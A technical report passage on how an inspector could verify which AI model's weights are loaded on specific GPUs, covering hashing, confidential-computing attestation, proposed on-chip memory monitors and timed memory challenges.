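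If the 26 seconds and the 269-fold speedup are both for SHA-3, the GPU hashed GPT2-XL in about a tenth of a second. At that rate, each chip would take just over half a second to hash its 50 GB, and all eight could do so at the same time. This would interrupt the service only briefly, but the estimate is extrapolated from a model less than a fortieth of the size.

Memory use depends on the method. Gan and Ghodsi's simplest version first copies all the tensors into one continuous block, which doubles the memory the model needs. On chip 3, the copy would take up 50 of the 91 GB that the developer keeps for the cache. Their fastest version reads the tensors where they are and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. NVIDIA offers a library that builds Merkle trees on its GPUs, so a developer would not have to write this code from scratch.

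If reading the whole model is too slow, an inspector can check random blocks against the root. Gan and Ghodsi's default blocks of 8,192 bytes would divide the 400 GB model into about 49 million. If the developer had altered 1% of them, 300 random checks would miss every altered block about 5% of the time. Liu and Tsai point out that the number of checks must grow as the altered share shrinks. To detect a single altered 100 MB tensor with the same 95% confidence, the inspector would need about 12,000 checks, and would still almost certainly miss a change to one block.

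### Between the check and the use

Besides being slow, hashing on the CPU can miss changes to the model. The host computer reads the model from disk, hashes it in its own memory and then copies it to the GPU, so anyone who can alter the data during or after the copy can change the model without affecting the hash. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the inspector's case, the developer controls the host, the link to the GPU and the copying software, and could hash the approved model and load another.

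Hashing on the GPU removes the copy between checking the model and using it, provided the code hashes the same bytes that the GPU will compute with. Spoczynski and Melara say this eliminates the gap between check and use, but their sample PyTorch code doesn't hash those bytes. It reads the model file once to hash it, then opens the file again to load the model into the host's memory. Someone who swapped the file between the two reads would pass the check. Even code that hashed the right bytes would leave time for changes after the hash, so the inspector would want new hashes at unpredictable moments.

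A fast hash on the GPU also proves little if the developer can replace the program that computes it. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the person running their software is honest and that an attacker tampers with the model before it reaches GPU memory. That assumption fits a company checking that a model it downloaded is genuine, but an inspector has to guard against the person running the software. Spoczynski and Melara plan to protect the program with Intel's TDX, a trusted execution environment, and TDX Connect, a planned extension that would bring the GPU inside the protected area. A table in their paper lists both hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as unavailable on current hardware. Their 2025 system therefore computes the fingerprint, but a verifier would still need hardware that can attest to the result.

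### Permitted models and forbidden models

Exact hashes work well for a list of permitted models. Any model not on the list fails, and the developer has to explain the difference or register the new version. A developer could try to cheat by preparing two models with the same hash, having the experts test the harmless one and loading the other. With SHA-256, finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

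A list of forbidden models gives the developer the opposite incentive, which is to avoid a match. Changing the last bit of one weight gives a banned model a new hash that isn't on the list. The regulator cannot list all the variants in advance. A layer with 1,000 channels has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits, and *ScaleBITS* notes that developers can reorder the channels in different MLP blocks (a main part of each layer) independently. A forbidden list would catch someone who ran a banned file unchanged. To catch someone trying to evade the list, the regulator needs to test what the model does or how closely its weights resemble the banned ones.

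Every new version of a model needs its own entry on a permitted list. Spoczynski and Melara describe deployments with thousands of variants for different subjects, languages and number formats. The list is even harder to maintain during training, because every step produces a new fingerprint even though most of the model stays the same. Jiang and colleagues found that each step of reinforcement learning changed between 0.6% and 1.2% of the stored weights in the six models they measured. A permitted list is therefore practical for a pod that serves one approved model for weeks, but close to useless for one that is training a model.

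### What a published hash gives away

Publishing the root R in a public registry would not expose a developer's secret weights. The root has 256 bits and the model has 3.2 trillion, so the root cannot contain the model. Hash functions such as SHA-256 also have what Gan and Ghodsi call preimage resistance, meaning that it is difficult to find an input that produces a given hash, so nobody could work backwards from R to the weights.

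A hash lets people confirm a guess. Someone who obtains what may be a stolen copy of the model can hash it to check whether it is genuine. Competitors can also see when the developer registers a new version, and a customer who learns the hashes behind two services can tell whether both services use the same model.

Publishing the hash of every tensor would reveal more. Ali and Cassioli suggest doing this so that a verifier can locate a change without an authentic copy. If the model is secret, competitors could use the hashes to see which layers the developer retrained between versions. They could also compare them with the hashes of openly available models and discover that the developer had built on one. Small or predictable tensors are easy to guess. If a tensor contains only zeros, anyone who guesses its name, format and shape can compute its hash and check the guess against the published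 one.

The developer can prevent most of this by publishing H(s ‖ R) instead of R, where s is a long random number, and giving s and R privately to the experts and the inspector. Outsiders cannot test guesses without s, and the developer cannot later claim a different model, because that would require finding another pair of values with the same hash. The public could no longer look up a model by its fingerprint, so this arrangement suits an inspector with confidential access better than a customer who wants to check a service alone.

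## How does today's hardware tie a fingerprint to a named chip?

A program can hash the weights on chip 3 quickly, but the developer controls the program. Confidential computing takes away part of that control, using hardware features that prevent a server's owner from reading or changing the memory of software running on it. NVIDIA was the first to build it into commercial GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H200s in the inspector's pod.

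Cloud customers use these features to keep their data from the cloud company. In the inspector's case, the developer also chooses the software that runs in the protected area, so the inspector needs proof of what the developer put there and assurance that the developer cannot interfere with it afterwards.

### A protected CPU and a protected GPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that is isolated from the machine's operator and can attest to the code it runs. On recent Intel and AMD server processors, this area can be a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and programs. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never receives. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

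In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that a firewall stops the host from reading or writing. In ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can change GPU memory freely. NVIDIA has published only parts of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest by intercepting traffic between an H100 and its software. They tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what those locations are for.

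A report from the GPU alone would show the inspector that chip 3 is genuine and correctly configured, but would show nothing about the software that fills its memory. Intel (2026), which runs a service for checking attestations, advises customers to attest the CPU and GPU together because the CPU's protected area manages the data and computations sent to the GPU.

### One attestation from start to finish

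Suppose a confidential virtual machine on the pod's Intel host controls chip 3. The GPU steps below follow Gu and colleagues. The CPU steps follow *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a design the inspector could adapt.

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU's fuses and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use the secret key.
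2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It then mixes the fused secret with measurements of the firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. The factory key signs a certificate for this one.
3. The host starts the virtual machine. Intel's TDX module, trusted software that manages such machines, hashes the starting image. If the developer supplies a different image, the measurement changes.
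4. The GPU driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 session keys. The host can see the memory through which the two exchange data, so they encrypt the data first.
5. The inspector sends a nonce. The GPU returns a report with 64 measurement records and the nonce, signed with the attestation key. The program in the virtual machine should check this report itself before it sends the GPU any weights.
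6. The program hashes the weights and places the nonce and the fingerprint in a part of the CPU's report reserved for such data. The CPU adds the image measurement and authenticates the whole with a secret key. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks the result and signs it. Intel calls the signed version a quote.
7. The inspector follows the GPU's five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using a trusted copy of the root, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. The inspector then compares the GPU's records with NVIDIA's reference values, the image measurement with that of the approved program, and the fingerprint with the registry.

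Intel's service can do much of the last step. It checks the CPU quote, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and returns one signed token with both results. In Intel's sample token, each GPU's entry includes an identity number, the nonce, the driver version, and whether debugging was off. The inspector still needs a record that links the identity number to the hardware in the rack.

A verifier can also check the GPU evidence locally, but Intel's local option still gets reference values and revocation notices from NVIDIA. A treaty partner using it would rely on two American companies for the chips, and on NVIDIA for current information on what a good GPU report looks like.

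### What an NVIDIA GPU report measures

In its introduction to the service that supplies reference values, NVIDIA lists six things that GPU attestation measures and checks:

- fixed hardware configuration
- firmware, including the VBIOS that starts the GPU
- the state of the hardware during start-up
- runtime states and configurations
- microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed proprietary data used in attestation

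The list does not include the weights. NVIDIA describes the "runtime states" on it as states and configurations of the GPU, rather than the contents of memory. NVIDIA also generates the reference values when it builds the driver and the VBIOS, so they cannot include the hash of a model that a customer loads later. None of the 31 detailed results per GPU in the current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* concern the data in memory. They cover things such as certificates, firmware versions, the nonce and debugging.

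NVIDIA warns that permanently disabling a faulty channel in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) changes the measurements in the GPU report, and that attestation then fails with drivers older than version 550.127.05. An honest developer using an older driver could therefore fail the inspector's check after a routine repair. The report still contains nothing about the data held in the working channels.

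The name of NVIDIA's "driver" measurements is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports loading a modified kernel driver and still passing GPU attestation. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but the process does not check the kernel driver directly. A modified driver is a risk because the driver handles the keys for the encrypted link. To detect one, the inspector has to rely on the CPU's measurement of the virtual machine.

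| Item | In the GPU's report? | In the CPU's report? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware and hardware configuration | Yes | No |
| GPU kernel driver | No | Yes, if the measured image covers it |
| Program that loads and runs the model | No | Yes, if the measured image covers it |
| Weights | No | Only if the program adds their hash |

### Inferring what is in memory

No component on today's servers looks into chip 3's memory and signs what it finds there. The inspector has to infer what is there from the two reports and from knowledge of the program. The argument has seven premises:

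1. The CPU quote is genuine, answers the inspector's nonce, and measures an image that the inspector has approved.
2. The program in that image hashes chip 3's share of the model, puts the hash in the quote, and copies the same bytes to the GPU.
3. The CPU ran the program as written, and the host could not change its memory.
4. The GPU report is genuine, comes from chip 3, and shows approved firmware in confidential mode.
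5. The program's encrypted link leads to the GPU that produced the report.
6. The GPU stored the bytes it received, and nothing has changed them since.
7. The hash in the quote matches the registry.

If all seven are true, the approved share is in chip 3's memory.

This removes the main weakness of hashing on an ordinary server. The hashing and the loading both happen inside the virtual machine, and the weights cross to the GPU encrypted, so the host cannot swap them on the way. The program itself can still change the weights after the hash, so the inspector has to check for code that could replace them later.

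If that program hashes one model and loads another, both reports will still be genuine and every signature will be valid. The inspector therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Without one, the inspector could use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or use a program that an independent party has already built and checked.

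The link to the GPU also rests partly on trust in NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On some of them, they found unencrypted details about commands, although the commands' contents were protected. Model weights travel by a route that uses NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, and the researchers listed that route's security as unknown. They expect the software to encrypt weights with a session key before transfer, but could not inspect it closely enough to confirm this.

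### PAL\*M

PAL\*M comes closest to the exchange the inspector needs. Chantasantitam and colleagues built it so that a developer could prove facts about a large model, such as its score on a test, without revealing the model. Their system runs on an Intel TDX server with one 94 GB H100.

Someone sends the system an operation to perform, a challenge and any inputs. The host saves the inputs to disk, but the program hashes them only as it loads them into protected memory, so any earlier change on disk would change the hash. The program then performs the operation, using the GPU if needed, and hashes the results. The signed quote covers the virtual machine's image, the operation, the challenge, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. If the program used the GPU, the evidence also includes the GPU's attestation.

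For a single answer from a model, the measurements are

h(prompt), h(model), h(tokenizer), h(answer), GPU attestation

where h is an ordinary hash such as SHA-256. When experts evaluate a model, the program hashes the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score. A verifier can join such proofs together. If the proof from the evaluation and the proof from a later answer contain the same model hash, the model that answered is the one the experts tested.

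Training data needed a different kind of hash, because datasets are often too large for protected memory and training programs read their records in random order. PAL\*M multiplies together a hash of each record and its position:

dataset hash = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

The calculation uses arithmetic with a 2,048-bit prime, which keeps the result short. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so an honest run always gives the same value. If the host serves a record from the wrong position, the value changes.

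Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, although two of their results are slightly higher. The table gives the extra time as a share of the total. The ranges cover different models and ways of reading the data.

| Operation | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% to 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1% to 2.3% |
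| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% |
| Evaluating a model | 0.1% to 11.2% |
| A chat session of 50 prompts | 3.8% to 11.4% |
| Proving a single inference | 45.5% to 66.4% |
| Preparing or summarising a dataset | 0.02% to 42.5% |

These figures compare PAL\*M with the same confidential server running without it, so they exclude the overhead of confidential computing. Most of the extra time went on hashing. Producing the CPU and GPU attestations took 0.7 to 1.6 seconds in every test. For a single inference with Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model, hashing took 27 seconds and the total time rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. At that rate, hashing the pod's 400 GB would take about 12 minutes. Hashing the model once for many answers would reduce the time added to each, but the inspector would get older evidence.

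The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches all possible runs of a protocol for one that violates a stated goal. In their model, the attacker controls the host, the disk and the network. Tamarin confirmed that this attacker cannot learn the secret keys or get a verifier to accept a forged quote, and that an accepted quote matches the installed image, the inputs the program loaded, and the output of the requested operation. This is strong evidence for the protocol's design, but the proof assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly and does not cover the prototype's Python code.

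The Tamarin model also treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit. It does not include a host that reassigns the GPU, because the researchers assume that the virtual machine and GPU have exchanged keys before the virtual machine starts. They also exclude denial of service, side channels (leaks through signs such as timing), devices inserted into the memory bus, and physical GPU swaps. A company renting a server from a large cloud provider might accept those exclusions, but the inspector has more reason to worry because the developer owns the building and can open the server.

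### Unlocking weights only on approved hardware

Most confidential-computing projects for AI aim instead to stop anyone from stealing the model. For example, in a design by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the model's owner encrypts the weights and can then store them anywhere. A server starts a protected program called a loader, which contains no secrets. The loader creates a temporary key pair and sends a key management service an attestation that includes the public key. If the attestation passes, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this loader can read it. The loader then decrypts the weights and runs the model.

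The paper describes two ways to include the GPU. In the first, the GPU has its own TEE, as the H100 does, and receives encrypted data. In the second, the system attaches an ordinary GPU to the CPU's protected area and blocks other software from reaching it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the second is "not airtight" because the weights travel to the GPU unencrypted.

With this design, an inspector can't confirm which model is loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want one loader to work with many models, so its measurement is the same for all of them. They also assume that the model's owner wants to protect the right model. The inspector can't assume this, because the owner is the suspect and could encrypt an unapproved model and give its key to the approved loader. To identify the model, the loader would have to include the hash of the decrypted weights in its quote, as PAL\*M does.

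The Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, names the model explicitly. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that each manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements allowed to unlock them. The model's builder and a custodian both sign the policy. The custodian runs a key broker, which sends the server a single-use challenge, then checks its CPU evidence and, if the policy requires it, its GPU evidence. The broker then encrypts the key for the server program that supplied the evidence. The program must regularly renew its permission or stop serving and erase the key.

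Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE ran this exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the server program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. Siddique's own run released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, which shows that the policy logic works. The public test suite passes 91 checks but skips the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, so an inspector would have to test the real hardware separately.

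The manifest could give a regulator acting as custodian some power, because the developer would need the regulator's cooperation each time it unlocked that copy of the approved model on a new server. But the manifest only controls where that one model may run. The developer could still run other models whose weights it holds unencrypted, so the manifest does not show an inspector which model a given chip is running. Siddique also points out that an approved measurement does not make the software safe, since an approved program with a function for exporting the weights can still export them.

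Companies already sell services of this kind. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that Cohere had added confidential computing to a service that runs models for businesses. The customer's software checks an attestation of both the CPU and the GPU before sending any data. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the measurements cover firmware, the operating system's kernel, the inference workload and its container policy, along with the GPU's firmware and driver. Cohere does not mention the weights. A customer concerned about privacy may not mind, since the protected area hides the data whichever model is inside it. An auditor checking the model's identity would need Cohere to confirm that the measured workload includes the weights, or to add their hash to the measurements.

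### When one model spans many chips

With the model spread over eight chips, the inspector needs eight GPU reports as well as the CPU quote. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an overall result with separate details for each. Eight genuine GPUs from another pod would also pass, so the inspector has to match all eight identity numbers with the declared chips.

The GPU reports do not show which share of the model went to which chip. The program that loads the model has to record this. It could do so by putting the following value in the CPU quote:

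H(nonce ‖ R ‖ ID₁ ‖ L₁ ‖ ID₂ ‖ L₂ ‖ … ‖ ID₈ ‖ L₈)

R is the root hash of the model's Merkle tree, L₁ to L₈ are its shard hashes, and ID₃ is the identity number of chip 3. If the quote contained only R, the inspector could conclude at most that the program had loaded the model somewhere on the eight chips.

The connections between the GPUs are another weak point. NVIDIA's first software for confidential H100s let a virtual machine use only one GPU. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allows several, but Gu and colleagues explain that it encrypts only the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs. Data on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, stays unencrypted for speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that H100s can instead communicate securely by sending data through the host. That would seriously handicap tensor parallelism, in which chips constantly exchange data.

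Whether this undermines the claim about memory depends on how the program loads the model. If it sends each chip its share of the weights directly from the CPU, the weights travel only over encrypted links. If it sends the weights to one chip, which passes them to the others over NVLink, someone with access to those connections could change the weights after the program has hashed them. In both cases, the results the chips exchange while answering a prompt are exposed.

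Newer hardware reduces the problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems built on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, that encrypt both NVLink and the link to the CPU. The inspector's H200s are Hopper chips, so the developer would have to replace them to get this protection.

Large pods also contain switches that pass data between GPUs and run their own firmware. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues used has four. Google Cloud has an attestation format that covers both switches and GPUs, and NVIDIA's attestation results for each GPU can include identifiers for that GPU's connections to the switches. An inspector could use these to check how the declared chips are wired together. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also covers attestation for the newer NVLink 6 switch and several network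 devices.

A model spread over 16 chips in two servers would need two virtual machines, each with its own quote. The two machines would have to check each other's attestations before exchanging data, and the inspector would have to confirm that both quotes are bound to the same nonce and together cover every share of the model. The published designs offer little guidance on this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the security of connections between accelerators from their paper's scope. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on a single GPU and assume that the model fits in its memory. They suggest that several machines could each prove their part of a training run, but do not say how a verifier should combine the proofs or what happens if one machine is corrupt.

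## Could chips be built to report their own memory contents?

With confidential computing, the inspector infers a chip's memory contents from the program that loaded them. If a component could read the memory directly and sign what it found, the inspector would not need to study that program's source code or show that the weights reached the right GPU and stayed there unchanged. Researchers have proposed several such components since 2023. The proposals differ mainly in where the component sits and how much of the rest of the chip the inspector must trust.

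### Snapshots by the chip's own firmware

An early proposal came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model. Shavit wanted governments to be able to check rules on large training runs without seeing a developer's data or code. The scheme has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally records the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights, to explain what the chips recorded.
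3. Governments track AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can train on a secret stock.

The firmware on chip 3 would interrupt the chip at a random moment and briefly freeze it. It would hash the region of memory that holds the weights and copy that region to the host, where the developer would store it. The firmware could then save the hash in a part of the chip that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip could sign the hash, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and stay frozen until the server confirms receipt. When the inspector arrives, the developer would have to produce data that match the hash.

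The snapshot has to be taken at a random moment because a developer who knew the time in advance could load the approved weights just beforehand. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. The main overhead is waiting, since all the chips in a training run may have to stop while one of them freezes. Shavit gives no measurements, but remarks that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than 20%.

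A snapshot from a training run is hard to interpret because the weights change at every step. The verifier would have to rerun parts of the training to confirm that the transcript leads to the recorded weights. Other researchers had already found ways to fool earlier methods of doing this, and Shavit left a secure method to future work. Shavit notes in a footnote that a deployed model is easier to check because its weights stay the same. The inspector could compare the hash directly with the registry.

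The firmware still has to find the weights. If it relied on the developer to say where they are, the developer could leave the approved model in that region and run another from elsewhere in memory. Shavit suggests recording the compiled code along with the weights, so that someone can check later which region the code used. A stricter option is to require a trusted server to approve and sign the code before the chip will run it.

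The developer must also be unable to install firmware that doesn't take snapshots. Shavit proposes that chipmakers sign only firmware that takes snapshots, and that chips reject unsigned or outdated versions. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

This approach might work on some existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's GPUs contain 10 to 40 small management processors. One of them reportedly has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. NVIDIA could perhaps add snapshots to chip 3 with a firmware update, but only NVIDIA could sign it, and outsiders would find it hard to audit code running on a proprietary chip.

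### A separate processor to do the checking

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed adding dedicated security hardware, which they call FlexHEG, to AI accelerators. They describe it more fully in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). FlexHEG has two components. The first is the guarantee processor, a small, open-source processor between the AI chip and the outside world. It can access the data and instructions that pass in and out, and some of the chip's internal state. The second is a tamper-proof enclosure around this processor, the AI chip and its memory. If someone breaks in, the enclosure's sensors trigger a circuit that erases the signing key.

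The guarantee processor would sign a conclusion, for example that a model's training used less than a stated amount of computation. In Shavit's scheme, the developer must later produce the recorded weights, although only inside a computing cluster that both sides trust. A guarantee processor could instead hash the weights on chip 3, compare the hash with the registry and sign a statement that the two match, without the weights ever leaving the enclosure. The owner or a group of governments could also configure the processor to enforce rules, for instance by blocking training runs above a certain size.

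Petrie and Aarne include Shavit's snapshots as the simplest of four ways to check what a chip has been doing. In their version, auditors receive the snapshots along with the code and data that explain how each one led to the next. Sharing this material reveals much about the developer's work, and checking it takes skilled engineers a long time, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that the logs could stay on site until there is an incident to investigate. In a more ambitious method, the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results.

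For this sampling, Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. That is about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Encryption could cost more, because data that leave the enclosure need protection from anyone who might read or change them on the way. They estimate about 75 operations per byte, which gives

share of computing power = bandwidth × 75 / operations per second

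For an H100, the result is about 0.5% for the link to the host, 3% for NVLink and 11% for HBM. The inspector's H200s have faster memory but the same peak arithmetic speed, so encrypting their HBM traffic would take about 18%. An enclosure that holds both the memory and the processor avoids the need to encrypt HBM traffic, which is the largest of these overheads. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden on developers at 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulations require the hardware, and 20% with high-level support.

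These estimates leave out the delay from passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as an open engineering question. That paper classes both FlexHEG and Shavit's snapshots as plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne do mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures electrical power. Power use can help distinguish types of workload but cannot identify a model's weights.

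### Where the monitor could sit

Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the guarantee processor.

| Location | Access to the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Direct | Needs the chip designer's help, and existing designs are proprietary |
| Separate chiplet beside the main processor | Depends on its connections | Very little space, and longer connections slow the memory |
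| HBM stack | Direct | Memory in 2025 had little or no programmable computing ability |
| Network card | On request, over the PCIe link | Other hardware could falsify the reply |
| Server management module or spare PCIe slot | Possibly on request, over the PCIe link | Off the main data path, so false readings are easier to supply |

The options in the last two rows are the easiest to add to existing servers. NVIDIA already allows other manufacturers' devices to read GPU memory without going through the CPU, a feature called direct memory access. A network card that handles 800 gigabits per second would need at least half a second to read chip 3's 50 GB of weights. But the request and the reply pass through several components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated developer might be able to substitute false data.

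NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks these reads. Unless NVIDIA changes how the mode works, an inspector using today's H200s can have either a firewall that keeps the host out of the GPU's memory or a card that can read that memory, but not both.

Petrie and Aarne prefer what they call an interlock, a component on the main data path that everything entering or leaving the accelerator must cross. The inspector could then treat the accelerator as a black box. They consider the network card the most promising place for other companies to build an interlock. But a network card carries traffic between servers, so traffic between chip 3 and its own memory never crosses it.

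### Guaranteeable Memory

Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025) proposes an open-source "guarantee chiplet", a small chip in the same package as the accelerator. It would sit beneath the stacks of HBM and observe the data going in and out of memory.

The chiplet could sign statements about three things. The simplest is a snapshot of memory, which on chip 3 would show whether the approved weights are there. The second is the instructions that the GPU receives, which would help with Shavit's problem of finding the weights because they show which parts of memory the program uses. The third is the result of checking samples of the computation and of the data transfers. For example, if the GPU multiplies an input by a weight matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 268 million multiplications, but the chiplet can check one of the 16,384 output numbers with only 16,384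 multiplications.

The sampled checks are the hardest of the three to make work. GPUs often combine several steps and keep the intermediate results inside the main processor, where a chiplet under the memory cannot read them. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that this hidden state would make recomputation difficult.

The chiplet's position is an advantage for snapshots because it can access the stored bytes without going through the main processor. This is why Petrie can claim that the design does not depend on the main processor's integrity. When a network card requests the contents of memory, a compromised main processor could return the approved weights while computing with others. The inspector still has to trust the chiplet and its key, which may be hard for a rival state.

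Petrie points to two further benefits. Several leading accelerators use the same HBM standard, so one design might suit chips from different companies. A chiplet buried under a memory stack is also difficult to reach without damaging the package.

Watching memory traffic could also help show whether the weights changed between being checked and being used. In principle, the chiplet could hash the weights once and then record whether anything has written to those addresses since. The hash and the write record together could give the inspector evidence about a full week, whereas Shavit's snapshots cover only scattered moments.

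However, an accelerator has several memory stacks and generally spreads data across them in small pieces so that it can read from all of them at once. Each chiplet would see only fragments of chip 3's share of the model. Either the chiplets would have to combine their results, or the experts would have to work out in advance which bytes belong in each stack. In both cases, the main processor's designer would need to disclose how the data is spread across the stacks.

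The chiplet's cost is uncertain. The closest figure for chip area is for a much simpler circuit block that checks whether a chip has a valid licence to run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 10,000 of these blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. A monitor would need far more capable circuits to hash memory at anything near the H200's 4.8 terabytes per second, and a slower monitor would require the chip to pause for longer.

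Changes in the memory industry could allow for such a monitor. Each HBM stack rests on a base die, which connects it to the main processor. In HBM3E, the type used in the H200, the base die only passes signals through, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The next generation, HBM4, has base dies made with more advanced logic technology. *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4, HBM4E*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that customers will be able to customise the base dies of the version after that, HBM4E. A large buyer could then ask for a monitoring circuit in the base die.

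However, the first custom HBM4E designs were probably settled before anyone had a monitoring circuit ready to include. TrendForce (2026) reported in January that Samsung expected to finish its design by June 2026, with SK hynix and Micron on similar schedules. The same report gives 2029 as the expected launch date for HBM5. NVIDIA is also designing its own base dies, according to another TrendForce report. If one company designs both the main processor and the component that monitors it, the inspector loses much of the independence that Petrie's design is meant to provide.

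### The wait for new chips

Even a finished design would take years to reach most data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerators, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. On those figures, if manufacturers started work in December 2026, the change would be complete 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between mid-2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a slower estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread use.

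By these figures, built-in monitors will come too late for much of the construction they were intended for. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as their target because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and AI developers may go on using that hardware long afterwards. In April 2025, they estimated that built-in hardware would take one to four years, so chipmakers could still have met the target if they had started at once and needed less than three. Chipmakers that started in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2027 at the earliest.

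Petrie and Aarne reply that developers don't have to wait for new accelerators. Companies could update the firmware on existing components or fit new network cards, which they think could take two to four years if the parts work well with current servers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also proposes a system that rival states could add to existing equipment. These faster approaches provide weaker evidence about memory, because a card on the PCIe link depends on other components to report the contents accurately.

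The other reply is to start the research before anyone needs the result. O'Gara and colleagues argue that because lead times are so long, technical work "cannot be purely reactive". IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype that industry could develop further. Petrie and Aarne's estimates total 2 to 10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure and 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor. They allow at least 28 more for software that describes and checks whole workloads, but an inspector who only needed to know which weights are in memory could do without most of that software.

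Starting research early would shorten the wait for future chips, but a three-year programme that began now would not produce a prototype until the end of 2029, and manufacturing would come after that. A chiplet cannot be added beneath the memory of the inspector's H200s. The options for those chips are a firmware update from NVIDIA or a card that reads the memory from outside.

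## Can a verifier test what is in memory without trusting the chip?

A verifier who trusts neither the chip's keys nor its firmware can still time the chip's answers. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks a question that requires reading the data and sets a deadline. The chip should meet the deadline if the data is in its own memory and miss it if the data has to come from somewhere slower. This test needs no new circuits in the chip, so an inspector could try it on the H200s in the pod.

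The deadline is what the hash of a nonce and the weights lacked. For chip 3, a memory challenge could work as follows.

1. During the evaluation, the experts prepare a secret list of keys and answers for chip 3's share of the model, like the earlier list of nonces.
2. On the day of the inspection, the inspector's timing device sends an unused key to the pod and starts its clock.
3. A program on chip 3 uses the key to choose parts of the share and computes a keyed hash of them, which nobody can work out in advance without the key.
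4. The device stops its clock when the answer arrives. The chip passes if the answer is correct and on time.

The clock has to belong to the inspector, because the developer could make the chip report any time at all.

### How late would a dishonest answer be?

If the challenge covers the whole 50 GB share, the shortest possible reading time is 50 GB divided by the bandwidth of the route the data takes. NVIDIA lists 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200's memory, 900 GB per second for NVLink and 128 GB per second for PCIe. The NVLink and PCIe figures count traffic in both directions, so data moving one way gets at most 450 and 64 GB per second, respectively. Fetching the share from the host over PCIe therefore takes at least 0.78 seconds.

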